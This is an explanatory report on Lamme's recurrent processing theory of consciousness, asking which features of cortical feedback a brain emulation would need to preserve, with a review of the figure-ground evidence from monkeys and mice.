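# Recurrent processing theory and brain emulation: which features of cortical feedback would have to be preserved

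## Background: cortical loops, conscious experience and brain emulation

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a theory of conscious perception that the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed from studies of the visual system. Lamme holds that a person consciously sees something when neurons at different stages of the visual cortex pass signals about it back and forth, and that this exchange is enough even if the person never attends to the thing or mentions it. A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular brain or brain region works, not only how it behaves. No one has emulated a human brain, but modellers already simulate pieces of cortex at very different levels of detail, which preserve different amounts of this exchange. Lamme's theory therefore raises the question of which features of the exchange an emulation would need before it could have any experience.

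### Experience and access

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal experience, which is what it is like to undergo something, from access, which is the availability of what is experienced for report, memory, reasoning and the control of action. Someone who glances at a full bookshelf for half a second will probably insist that she saw the whole shelf, dozens of spines in many colours, yet she can name perhaps three titles. Judging by her answers, she has access to only a few of the books. On Block's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), a mental representation is access-conscious if it is "poised for free use in reasoning" and for the direct control of action and speech. A content therefore counts as accessible if she could use it, even if she never does.

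Researchers disagree about whether she experienced the spines she cannot describe. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 public debate between proponents of the main theories. Stanislas Dehaene, who defends the global neuronal workspace theory, holds that a content becomes conscious when a network spanning frontal and parietal cortex amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. He takes experience to be sparse, so on his view she processed the unnamed spines without experiencing them. Lamme thinks a theory must explain the richness of experience, and he treats the broadcast as the basis of access alone. He calls the two conditions "seeing" and "knowing", and his *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) asks which of them visual consciousness is. He also concedes that the disagreement is partly about which criterion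 of consciousness to adopt.

The dispute is hard to settle because the usual evidence for experience is what people report, and a report demonstrates access. The same problem would arise with an emulation. If it produced the words "I see something orange", that would show that information about the colour had reached its speech circuits. On Lamme's view, this is separate from whether anything looked orange.

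### The visual cortex and its connections

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that affect other neurons through junctions called synapses. A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the outside world in which a suitable stimulus makes the neuron spike.

According to Lamme, the human brain has 30 to 40 visual areas, but the argument mostly concerns a few of them. Most visual information enters the cortex through V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Neurons in V1 have small receptive fields and respond to local features such as the orientation of an edge. V2 is the next stage. From V2, one route runs forward through V4, which contributes to colour vision among other things, to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to whole objects and faces. Another branch leads to V5, also known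 as MT, whose neurons respond to motion. Neuroscientists call this arrangement a hierarchy because neurons at each stage combine the outputs of many neurons at the stage below, so they have larger receptive fields and respond to more complex features.

The visual areas do not form a single sequence. V5, for example, is not a step on the way to IT, and some areas have many more connections than others. *A new low*, the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch's review of the evidence on RPT, points out that V1 has no direct connections with IT. V2 also has denser links to the later areas than V1 does. A signal from IT must therefore pass through intermediate areas to influence V1, and a model that left those areas out would have to supply some other route.

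Each cortical area is a few millimetres thick and has six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. Schroeder, Mehta and Givre (1998), in *A Spatiotemporal Profile of Visual System Activation*, measured the flow of current at different depths in awake macaques and found that in V1 and V2 a visual stimulus first excites layer 4, in the middle, and then the layers above and below it. Feedback, by contrast, largely avoids layer 4.

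Three kinds of connection link all these neurons:

- Feedforward connections carry signals up the hierarchy, as from V1 to V2.
- Horizontal connections join neurons within one area, so that a neuron can respond to what its neighbours are receiving.
- Feedback connections run from a higher area to a lower one, as from V5 to V1.

Recurrent processing is activity in which horizontal and feedback connections act on neurons that the feedforward signal has already reached. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness*, a review of experiments, describes feedback as amplifying and focusing activity in the lower areas, but adds that the function of this modulation remains contested. Lamme's theory concerns the activity that travels through these connections, not the connections themselves, which are present in dreamless sleep as well as in waking.

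### One image, followed through the cortex

When a photograph of a tangerine appears on a screen, the signal passes from the retina through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and reaches V1 in people after 55 to 70 milliseconds (ms). The magnocellular pathway, which carries coarse and fast-changing information, runs about 10 to 15 ms ahead of the parvocellular pathway, which carries fine detail and colour. Activity then spreads upwards from V1. According to Kozuch, it reaches the top of the visual hierarchy at about 100 ms and the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and deliberate control, at about 150 ms.

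Figures like these go back to Lamme and his colleague Pieter Roelfsema, who named this first wave the feedforward sweep in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000). They pooled 48 studies of how soon neurons in different cortical areas respond to a sudden stimulus. According to the summary in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, the latencies left each stage only about 10 ms in which to pass its activity on. A typical neuron needs about that long between one spike and the next. So most neurons must hand the signal on with their next spike, before they can take account of anything coming back, and the front of the wave is essentially free of feedback. (Lamme's recent figure for the frontal motor areas is later, about 200 ms, where the pooled studies had given about 150 ms for motor cortex too. The disagreement makes little difference to what follows,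 which mostly concerns the visual areas.)

During the feedforward sweep, some neurons respond to the colour orange, others to a round outline, and others in higher areas to fruit or faces. On Lamme's account, the sweep alone seems unable to combine these responses so that the colour and the outline belong to one tangerine in front of a background. For that, neurons in the lower areas have to change their responses based on signals from higher areas and from neighbouring neurons.

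Each area sends signals down as well as up as soon as it responds, so feedback begins before the feedforward sweep has finished. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* puts the shortest delay before feedback reaches the next lower area at about 10 ms. V2 can therefore act on V1 before IT has responded to the picture. "Feedforward" and "recurrent" describe phases of processing in a single area, and different areas can be in different phases at the same time. Signals of deliberate attention, which originate in frontal and parietal cortex, reach the early visual areas much later, after 150 to 170 ms at the earliest and mostly between 200 and 300 ms. For a time, then, loops run within the visual cortex without any contribution from the frontal lobes.

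The same paper notes that experimenters have recorded quick local feedback in anaesthetised animals. If those animals experience nothing, then some feedback alone is not enough for experience. Defenders of RPT can reply that the theory always assumed background conditions, such as the arousal that the brainstem sustains, or that the recurrence has to be of the right extent and kind. Both replies make the theory harder to apply to a computer, because someone must then specify those conditions or the required extent and kind of recurrence.

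These times warrant some caution, because many come from monkeys, whose smaller brains respond faster. Neurons in monkey IT respond within about 100 ms, whereas VanRullen's review of rapid recognition cites scalp recordings that suggest 150 to 170 ms for the equivalent stage in people. Other human data fit the 100 ms figure better. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The first wave of responses to very fast streams of pictures peaked at about 100 ms.

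Eickhoff, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026), in *Non-invasive mapping of the temporal processing hierarchy in the human visual cortex*, combined MEG with brain scans of five people to estimate when each visual area contributes to the overall response. V1 had made a quarter of its contribution by 89 ms and three quarters by 199 ms, compared with averages of 151 and 258 ms for the later visual areas. These are not arrival times, so they do not conflict with a first response in V1 at 55 to 70 ms. They indicate that V1 is still active when the later areas are well into their own response, and Eickhoff and colleagues caution against reading the delays as one area following another. This overlap is a precondition for re-entry, in which feedback from a higher area arrives in a lower area that is still active. It does not demonstrate re-entry, since V1 might stay active for reasons other than feedback.

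### What a brain emulation is, and how detailed it can be

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, distinguish an emulation from a mere simulation by its mechanism. They compare this to weather forecasting. One program might predict tomorrow's rain from statistics of previous days, another by computing the movement of the atmosphere, and the two might give the same forecast. An emulation is like the second program because its parts correspond to parts of the brain and interact as those parts do, so one can hope that it will also behave correctly in situations for which nobody has data.

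The most foreseeable route, in their view, begins with high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue, from which software reconstructs the neurons and synapses in three dimensions. Modellers must then add what the images do not show, such as the strength of each synapse and how each type of cell responds to input. They can choose how much of this detail to add. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap to whole-brain emulation considered eleven levels of resolution, from a single equation for an entire population of neurons to individual molecules. This report sorts those levels into four broad groups.

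| Level of detail | Variables in the model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-mass and rate models | Average activity of a population, or the average firing rate of each neuron | Individual spikes |
| Point-neuron spiking models | The voltage of each neuron and the moment of each spike | The neuron's shape, and so the place on it where an input arrives |
| Neurons with dendrites | Voltages at many points along the neuron's branches (its dendrites) | Most of the chemistry inside the cell |
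| Molecular detail | States of receptors, ion channels and signalling proteins, in the limit single molecules | Very little, at an enormous cost in data and computing |

Some features of cortical feedback can be modelled at several of these levels, while others require a minimum level of detail. A modeller can include conduction delays, the times that spikes take to travel, in a rate model as easily as in a spiking one, and can give even a coarse model separate populations for the six layers. Only models at the point-neuron level or above represent the exact timing of spikes. Whether feedback lands on the far tips of a neuron's branches or close to its cell body can make a difference only in models that give neurons branches. Detail also varies within a level. Modellers often simplify a neuron of thousands of compartments to far fewer with only a gradual rise in error, and Linssen and Koene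 say that no established rule fixes how many are adequate.

Linssen and Koene propose testing the emulated individual on a wide range of skills, comparing the results with the original person's, and achieving as much fidelity as the budget allows. This is a sensible way to engineer a capable emulation, but they explicitly take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and leave the debates about consciousness outside their paper. RPT makes that omission a problem. If experience depends on loops of activity in sensory cortex, a less detailed model might pass every test of skill and yet lack the loops, or have them in a form that does not give rise to experience. A more detailed model might also reproduce much that makes no difference to experience. Linssen and Koene's own candidates for details that may hardly show in behaviour include cell metabolism and the local regulation of blood flow.

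Preserving experience is also a different task from preserving a person. Reconstructions of the fly larva brain have missed some synapses, and Linssen and Koene observe that comparable errors in a human scan could erase memories. An emulation with such gaps might lose much of the original person's identity even if its visual loops worked well.

The question, then, is how coarse an emulation can be and still keep whatever RPT says experience depends on. This matters largely for moral reasons. Linssen and Koene write that a simulated individual would potentially have a claim to human rights. On many views in ethics, that claim would rest largely on whether the individual can feel anything, because a being that feels nothing cannot suffer. Someone who demands too much biological detail may therefore mistreat an emulation that has experiences, while someone who demands too little may protect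 one that has none, or may have her own brain scanned because she wrongly expects to go on having experiences as the emulation.

RPT allows an unusually wide range of candidates for consciousness. Kozuch notes that the choice between local theories, on which activity in visual areas can suffice, and theories that require the prefrontal cortex matters for animals, few of which have prefrontal areas resembling ours. It matters for emulations too. Theories that require prefrontal involvement rule out a model of the visual cortex alone, with no means of speaking or acting, but on Lamme's theory it could be a serious candidate. RPT does not address whether bare visual experience, without pleasure or pain, would give such a model much of a moral claim.

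## Lamme's theory and four ways to read it

Lamme holds that recurrent processing is necessary and sufficient for phenomenal experience. Someone experiences the orange of the tangerine if and only if neurons in her sensory cortex process that colour recurrently, provided certain background conditions hold. She need not think that she is seeing it. Closer To Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* quotes Block calling the view "basically a truncated form of the global workspace account", because it includes the recurrent activity at the back of the head but not the broadcast to the rest of the brain.

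Block adds that defenders of such views do not think recurrent activity is sufficient by itself. Kozuch agrees, but he mentions the need for background conditions once and then leaves it implicit. That is fine when discussing waking people, whose brainstems are already working, but an emulation has no background conditions unless someone models them.

### How the theory developed

In 2000, Lamme and Roelfsema distinguished the feedforward sweep from recurrent processing and suggested that the difference might help explain why some vision is conscious and some is not. In papers from 2003 and 2004, Lamme treated awareness and attention as independent. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), he argued that evidence about the brain should help decide which states count as conscious. Most researchers had relied on introspection and report to decide this. In *How neuroscience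 will change our view on consciousness* (2010), he described four stages of processing and made an argument about the stage at which experience begins.

Lamme has sometimes stated his theory more cautiously than others who explain it. In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues report, he says the theory's main proposal is that local recurrence "might already be sufficient" for a conscious percept.

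### Two lists of four stages

Lamme has published two different lists of four stages, and readers can easily confuse them because stage 3 is the decisive one in both. The earlier list classifies brain activity by how far it spreads and whether it only runs forward or also loops back.

| | Activity within visual areas | Activity that also reaches frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Stage 1: extraction of features, without experience | Stage 2: preparation and control of actions, without experience |
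| Recurrent | Stage 3: phenomenal experience ("seeing") | Stage 4: access as well ("knowing") |

Attention determines how far a signal spreads, but on Lamme's scheme researchers can't infer anything about experience from that spread. He cites experiments in which images that people did not see still activated frontal regions and made them hold back a response. He counts this stage 2 processing as unconscious because the signal only travelled forward.

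The four stages do not follow one another in strict sequence. Lamme dates the end of stage 1 to about 100 ms after the image appears, and the start of local recurrence to around 200 ms, as the sweep reaches frontal motor areas. The first feedback within the visual cortex comes much earlier, and Kozuch counts recurrence from that point. Perhaps Lamme is dating the sustained exchange between areas. Even so, a modeller trying to reproduce the time course would get a different one from Lamme than from Kozuch.

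The later list, in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020), classifies how visible an image is to a viewer. In the strictest test, the viewer presses one button if she saw something and another if she did not. If her answers are no better than guesses, the image is fully invisible. With a slightly stronger image, she may beat chance while still insisting that she saw nothing, and Lamme calls that image subjectively invisible. This can happen with masking, in which a second image follows the first so closely that it hides it, and it also happens in blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 guess correctly about things they say they cannot see.

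A viewer may also miss an image because her attention is elsewhere, as when people counting passes in a ball game overlook a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. She would see the image if she attended to it, whereas no effort will reveal a masked image. Lamme therefore treats the unattended image as a separate case.

| Stage (2020) | Typical causes | What vision does at this stage for the first time |
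|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully invisible | Anaesthesia, very strong masking | Extracts features and sorts them into categories, including faces |
| 2. Subjectively invisible | Masking, blindsight | Lets neighbouring features influence one another, and draws some inferences from them |
| 3. Unattended | Attention occupied by something else | Groups distant features into objects and separates figure from background |
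| 4. Attended | Ordinary looking | Nothing new in vision itself (memory, decision and report now have access to the result) |

Stages with the same number in the two lists do not correspond directly. Stage 2 of the earlier list is a purely feedforward signal that has travelled a long way, whereas in stage 2 of the later list features already interact. For instance, the brightness of one patch alters the apparent brightness of its neighbour. Lamme reports that researchers have found neural correlates of such interactions, to some extent, even in anaesthetised animals. If horizontal connections produce some of these effects, then by his own account some recurrent processing in the broad sense occurs without experience, and the theory needs a narrower notion of recurrence than "any activity that is not feedforward".

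### Perceptual organisation as the boundary

Perceptual organisation, which appears at stage 3 of the later list, is the process by which vision combines distant features into objects and determines which object is in front. Lamme's standard example is a square made of short lines that slant one way, on a background of lines that slant the other way. Only the difference in slant distinguishes the square from the background, so a neuron that responds to one small patch of the image cannot detect the square on its own.

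Lamme reaches this boundary by elimination. A visual function that continues while the viewer sees nothing cannot be enough for seeing, which rules out feature extraction, category recognition and part of visual inference. Perceptual organisation remains a candidate because masking and anaesthesia abolish it but inattention does not. Lamme calls his survey simplified and admits exceptions. For instance, researchers disagree about whether the brain still completes an illusory triangle when the shapes that induce it are invisible. He also treats the result as a correlation, since a function that always accompanies experience need not generate it.

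A more basic difficulty is that the elimination yields perceptual organisation only if people experience the images they fail to attend to. Dehaene thinks they do not. If he is right, perceptual organisation is another function the brain performs without experience, and it too should be eliminated under Lamme's own rule. The survey of functions therefore supports a real difference between stages 2 and 3, but a separate argument is needed to show that experience begins at stage 3.

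One of Lamme's several arguments for placing experience before report comes from his early work with monkeys. He noticed that recurrent activity in visual cortex correlated with the visibility of a stimulus, whereas the animal's report, an eye movement, could vary with its criterion for responding. This led him to propose that recurrent activity is enough for experience and that reporting it is a further step.

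A second comes from memory experiments. Viewers see an array of objects and then the same array with one object changed, and they usually fail to notice the change. But if a cue marks the position of that object during the interval between the arrays, they can identify the original object. Lamme infers that they had a detailed representation of the whole first array, which the second array then overwrote. On his view, people saw the objects but forgot them before they could report them.

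People may have a detailed representation without a rich experience. Dehaene describes experiments in which a cue that arrives hundreds of milliseconds after a faint stimulus makes people conscious of a stimulus they would otherwise have missed. The viewers of the array may likewise have experienced the critical object only after the cue indicated it.

Lamme also argues that a theory of vision has to explain why we see a face together with its colour, shape and movement, and that recurrent interactions join these features. Higher-order theorists hold that a state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. In Lamme's view, this extra step comes after the features have been joined, so it leaves the unity of experience unexplained. Workspace theorists can reply that the broadcast integrates information too. Lamme grants this, but he thinks the broadcast joins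 vision to other senses, emotions and plans, and so comes too late to explain the step from not seeing to seeing. He adds that an illusion persists even in someone who knows it is an illusion. If global integration produced the percept, he would expect knowledge to be able to correct it.

He had already sharpened this emphasis on integration in *The function of conscious vision*, part of a 2015 paper. There he proposes that a representation requires consciousness once no single dedicated module can carry it and several have to interact. For example, the first spikes of face-selective neurons in monkeys distinguish a face from other objects. The neurons distinguish viewpoints and expressions only about 50 ms later, and identities that hold across viewpoints only after about 200 ms. Lamme thinks that by then these neurons have established recurrent interactions with others, and that seeing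 a particular person's face belongs to this later phase.

He then raises an objection to his own proposal. V1 can detect a black line on a white page within a few spikes, apparently without modules having to cooperate, and yet we see the line. He answers that many areas represent the line at different spatial scales, and that we experience the precise line only when these representations are integrated. He supports this by noting that lines are easier to mask than faces. This answer saves the proposal but makes it hard to think of any stimulus, however simple, that would count against it.

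### Kozuch's formulation

Lamme never stated the theory formally, so Kozuch builds a formulation from commitments that recur in the literature. His first version says that a visual content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops between V1 and a higher area represent it. He divides this into a processing claim, that recurrent processing is essential for consciousness, and a locational claim, that the loops run between V1 and a higher area. Experiencing motion would then consist of a loop between V1 and V5, and experiencing colour of a loop between V1 and V4.

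He then makes three amendments:

- He restricts the theory to what he calls lower-level content, such as brightness, hue, shape and motion. Seeing something *as a dog* may involve loops between IT and the areas just below it, and he leaves that case aside. The areas that specialise in lower-level content sit in the middle of the hierarchy, so the locational claim now requires mid-level areas.
- He replaces "V1" with "early visual areas", because V2 may be necessary as well. The evidence is mixed. Monkeys that have lost V2, but whose direct links from V1 to higher areas are intact, fail to perceive complex shapes and still perceive brightness, so V2 may matter only for complex properties.
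- He requires that loops represent the content "in the right way", since some kinds of recurrence may not be enough, or may have to last for some minimum time.

Two bodies of evidence then lead him to revise the thesis further. Some patients with severe damage to V1 still have occasional visual experiences, and in some experiments the brain seems to process a stimulus for up to 450 ms before any experience of it. His final main thesis is that a lower-level content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it stably, actionably and in the right way. This version drops the location and adds two conditions. A representation is actionable if other parts of the cognitive system can use it as a sign that something is present, and stable if it remains usable under disturbance. He keeps the location in two auxiliary theses, that loops between early and mid-level areas are sufficient for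 lower-level experience and that such experience typically occurs in them.

If the main thesis is right, an emulated brain does not need a V1 as such, so long as it has loops that represent brightness, hue and the rest. Kozuch also allows that loops involving prefrontal cortex might produce some kind of consciousness, though probably not an experience of colour, because prefrontal areas do not specialise in representing colour.

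Lamme wanted experience to be independent of access. Actionability, by contrast, requires that other parts of the system be able to use the content, which comes close to requiring access, depending on whether other visual areas count as "other parts".

The phrase "in the right way" is the most open to interpretation. It could turn out to cover conduction delays, cortical layers, receptors or spikes. Kozuch warns that defenders could use the phrase to rescue the theory from any counterexample, and he would accept only independently motivated amendments.

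### The four readings

In a living cortex, feedback loops occur together with their timing, their perceptual function and the chemistry that carries them, so someone who studies brains seldom has to say which of these the theory is about. A modeller can keep some of them and discard the rest, so this report distinguishes four readings of "recurrent processing". The classification is this report's own, but each reading has some basis in published texts.

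On the wiring reading, the physical system itself must contain the causal loops. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig and colleagues, 2019) treats RPT this way, grouping it with theories of causal structure, on which consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another. The paper criticises all such theories because a network without loops can reproduce the behaviour of one with them. The wiring reading therefore comes from critics of RPT, and Lamme has not proposed it himself. It requires the hardware running an emulation to have components that act on each other in loops, as V1 and V4 do. A conventional computer may lack such loops, however accurate its program.

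On the dynamical reading, the loops must exist in the model rather than in the hardware. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, call RPT a computational functionalist theory, meaning that experience depends on the computation a system performs and not on its material. They count the "causal topology" of the information processing, roughly the pattern of what influences what, among the relevant computational functions. They conclude that, on this theory, a purely feedforward artificial network would remain unconscious no matter how intelligent it became. Doerig's group and Chandaria's agree that Lamme's loops matter, but they classify the theory differently because they disagree about whether the loops must exist in the machine or in the computation.

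Kozuch describes recurrent processing as a dynamic interaction and suggests that stability might consist in synchronous firing, or in neurons settling into a self-sustaining pattern. On the dynamical reading, an emulation could run on any hardware, but its modelled neurons must influence one another in loops with the right time course.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, list indicators for assessing AI systems and derive two of them from RPT. One is that the system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence, as when a module takes its own earlier output as input. This is close to the dynamical reading but weaker, since it does not require delays or anything else specific to cortex. The other is that the input modules generate organised, integrated perceptual representations. A program could satisfy the first without the second, for example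 by looping over its input without separating an object from its background. Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as an assumption, and Chandaria and colleagues also work within it when they classify RPT.

Their second indicator belongs to the functional reading, on which the perceptual work is what counts. Lamme's own texts favour this reading more than his theory's name suggests. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* he makes perceptual organisation central to the step from unconscious to conscious vision, and says recurrent connections mediate it. In the summary table in Mudrik and colleagues, the theories' own proponents list RPT under functionalism and explain that the functions in question "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains".

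If that is what Lamme means, recurrence is necessary only in the way that feathers are necessary for flight in birds, and a system that organised a scene by other means could have experience too. According to the same table, the basic mechanisms of experience could extend to insects. Insects have no cortex, so it would be odd to hold that view and also require six cortical layers. On the functional reading, an emulation must group features, separate figures from their backgrounds and draw the usual visual inferences, but it can do so by any mechanism.

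The biological reading has the least support. In the table, Lamme adds that recurrent processing may selectively activate NMDA receptors, which play a role in lasting changes at synapses, and he suggests perceptual learning as a further function. He writes "possibly" before both. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, he also asks whether theories like his need a missing ingredient to avoid attributing experience to very simple devices, and a biological property could be that ingredient.

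On this reading, an emulation must include the relevant receptors or synaptic changes, which only the more detailed models represent individually. A stricter version requires the living tissue itself. No program could meet that requirement, however detailed, because it would only simulate the tissue.

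## Late activity in the primary visual cortex and the perception of figures

All four readings rely on evidence that recurrent processing accompanies seeing. The oldest such evidence comes from experiments with the textured square that Lamme uses as his standard example. For *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, Lamme (1995) recorded from V1 in awake macaques that had learned to find the square and move their eyes to it. Some displays consisted of slanted lines, and others of moving dots in which only the direction of motion set the square apart.

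V1 receptive fields are typically about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, so each covers only a small part of the square or the background. On some trials the lines inside a neuron's receptive field belonged to the square, and on others identical lines belonged to the background while the square was elsewhere on the screen. A neuron that responded only to the contents of its receptive field would fire equally in both cases.

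For about the first 100 ms after the display appears, a V1 neuron's response depends on the slant of the lines and is the same for square and background. After that, the neuron fires more if the lines in its receptive field belong to the square. This extra firing is called figure-ground modulation. In *Integration*, a later review of these experiments, Lamme describes it as a moderate change on top of a response that the local lines still dominate. The neuron therefore still signals slant, but its firing rate also reflects the layout of the scene.

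Almost every cell in Lamme's 1995 recordings behaved this way. The extra firing occurred only when the receptive field lay inside the square, and was absent even just outside the border. Lamme argued that edge detection could not explain this asymmetry. The interior response does depend on the border in one respect, because the modulation starts there and then fills in the area between. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* reports that V1 neurons distinguish line orientation at about 40 ms, the borders of the square about 40 ms later, and the square itself after about another 40 ms.

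The modulation also follows what the viewer sees when the lines alone do not determine whether a patch is figure or background. Zipser and colleagues used small differences between the two eyes' images to create an impression of depth, so that the same patch of texture appeared either as a square floating in front of a moat or as background behind a hovering frame. Lamme reports in *Integration* that V1 neurons always fired more when the patch looked like a figure. However, some experiments in monkeys found that V1 neurons responded to the border between textures but did not distinguish the inside of a figure from the background, and the response to the inside matters most for Lamme's argument.

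### Anaesthesia, masking and missed figures

Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, recorded from V1 neurons in monkeys, first awake and then anaesthetised. Anaesthesia removed the figure-ground modulation, so the neurons' responses no longer distinguished figure from background, but it did not affect their tuning to orientation and motion.

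Some influence from outside the receptive field survives anaesthesia. Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen studied it in 146 V1 cells of anaesthetised macaques by comparing the response to a single line with the response to the same line surrounded by others. Lamme responds that the surviving effects are mostly short-range, and that effects reflecting the layout of a whole scene appear only in awake animals.

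Figure-ground modulation in monkeys disappears under anaesthesia. This seems to be a demanding test of a signal's link to conscious perception, because another visual signal persists under anaesthesia. When the two eyes receive conflicting images, a person may see only one of them, and activity in early visual areas changes accordingly. Researchers once thought these changes were directly linked to conscious perception. But *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) describes recordings from 127 cells in five anaesthetised mice in which conflict still strongly suppressed the response to the target image. Anaesthetics alter signalling throughout the brain, however, so they could abolish both experience and figure-ground modulation without either depending on the other.

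Another of Lamme's experiments used masking in awake monkeys, which had to locate a textured square that a second pattern soon replaced. When the second pattern followed within 50 ms, the monkeys did no better than chance and figure-ground modulation was absent, although V1 neurons still responded vigorously and selectively to the slant of the texture's lines. At longer intervals, both the modulation and the monkeys' performance recovered.

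Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, compared trials with the same kind of image but different outcomes. The monkeys had to look towards the square if there was one and keep their gaze on the centre if there was none, which was the case on 20% of trials. They also kept their gaze on the centre on about 8% of the trials with a square, as if they had not seen it. On those trials the activity after about 100 ms was suppressed, and the modulation was entirely absent. This is the closest link between the modulation and perception in the monkey work, because the monkeys missed the square without the influence of a drug or a mask.

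Supèr, van der Togt and colleagues (2003) found, in *Internal State of Monkey Primary Visual Cortex (V1) Predicts Figure–Ground Perception*, that V1 was more active before the stimulus appeared on trials in which the monkey went on to report it. The animal's state before the trial might therefore influence both the late modulation and the eye movement that serves as its report, so the two could occur together even if the modulation contributed nothing to seeing. An emulated V1 given the same picture might likewise produce the late signal or not, depending on its activity beforehand.

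### Attention, decision and movement

Modulation in V1 is stronger when a monkey attends to the figure, so the late activity might reflect attention to the square. Lamme replies in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* that inattention weakens V1 responses without making their orientation tuning less sharp, and that figure-ground signals persist when people's attention is elsewhere. This is good evidence that attention does not create the modulation.

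The missed squares raise a problem for Lamme's account, however. Supèr and colleagues (2003) compare the misses to human inattention and absent-mindedness. If the monkeys missed the squares because their attention lapsed, Lamme's account implies that the modulation should have survived. Lamme instead treats the misses as failures of seeing, and it is hard to tell from a monkey's behaviour which explanation is right.

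On trials where the monkey reports the square, some of the late activity could also come from preparing to look at it. V1 activity rises about 100 ms before an eye movement, most strongly at the location the eyes are about to move to. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme argue that the late activity belongs to a perceptual stage, after purely sensory processing but before decision and movement. The 1998 recordings also showed modulation in monkeys that were holding their gaze still, so a planned eye movement is unlikely to be its only source.

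Reward is a less plausible explanation for the basic effect. That effect is a difference between trials with the square on the receptive field and trials with the square elsewhere, and the monkey is rewarded for finding the square in both. Reward could more easily explain the difference between reported and missed squares, because a monkey that does not expect a square may also differ in motivation.

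### Feedback, horizontal connections and feedforward alternatives

The delay before modulation appears is weak evidence by itself that the modulation depends on feedback from higher areas. Feedback connections carry signals about as fast as feedforward ones, while horizontal connections within V1 are about ten times slower, so a late signal could come from the horizontal connections instead.

Lesions give better evidence about where the signal comes from. Lamme and colleagues removed most of the visual cortex surrounding V1 and V2 in a monkey, including all or part of V3, V4 and V5. Before the operation, V1 neurons responded more strongly across the whole square, first at its borders and then in the middle. After the operation, only the extra response at the borders remained. Lamme infers that horizontal connections, or loops between V1 and V2, detect the borders, and that filling in the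 middle needs feedback from higher areas. Roelfsema and colleagues reproduced this division in a network of spiking neurons, where horizontal inhibition produced the response at the borders and excitatory feedback produced the response in the middle.

Other interventions gave mixed results. Chemically silencing V2 had no effect on short- and medium-range contextual effects in V1. Cooling V5 changed figure-ground signals in V1, V2 and V3, but the change came in the early part of the response, and the displays used relied more on contrast than on grouping distant lines. Lamme concludes that some contextual effects depend on feedback and others do not.

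Some signals about figures also arrive too early for Lamme's late phase. In *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, Williford and von der Heydt (2016) recorded from V2 while macaques viewed complex photographs. About half the neurons signalled border ownership (which side of an edge the object was on) within 70 ms, only about 30 ms after they first responded. In V4, *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* found a similar gap of 27 ms between the first response and the figure-ground signal. These gaps are long enough for quick loops between neighbouring areas, but too short for a long exchange across the whole visual hierarchy.

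Hans Supèr, first author of the 2001 study, later argued that feedforward connections can separate figure from ground. In *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010) present a model that does so without feedback. They also point out that removing higher visual areas while sparing V2 impairs figure-ground perception, but the animal can still detect a textured figure. They conclude that segmentation can occur without feedback from those areas and without awareness. A supporter of Lamme's account could reply that the animal was using the border signal, which survives the lesion. *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* gives feedback a supporting role, though it also cites patients in whom V1 alone was not enough to segregate simple figures.

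If Supèr is right, a feedforward emulation might organise scenes as people do, which would satisfy the functional reading of recurrent processing theory but not the dynamical one.

### Silencing late activity in mice

Recordings and lesions cannot easily establish whether the late V1 response is necessary for perceiving a figure. A recording shows only a correlation, and a lesion is permanent. Optogenetics allows finer control. Experimenters insert a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, then use light to change those neurons' activity within milliseconds.

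*Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* reports that mice can detect a figure that differs from its background only in orientation, even when the figure's size and position vary. As in monkeys, their V1 neurons responded more strongly to figures than to the background, and most strongly at the edge between the two.

Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, silenced V1 optogenetically during the delayed phase of its response and found that the mice needed this phase to segregate the figure from the background. Higher visual areas also showed figure-ground modulation, and silencing them reduced the modulation in V1. The experiment therefore provided causal evidence, which the monkey recordings lacked, that higher areas contribute to the late V1 signal and that the animal's behaviour depends on late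 V1 activity.

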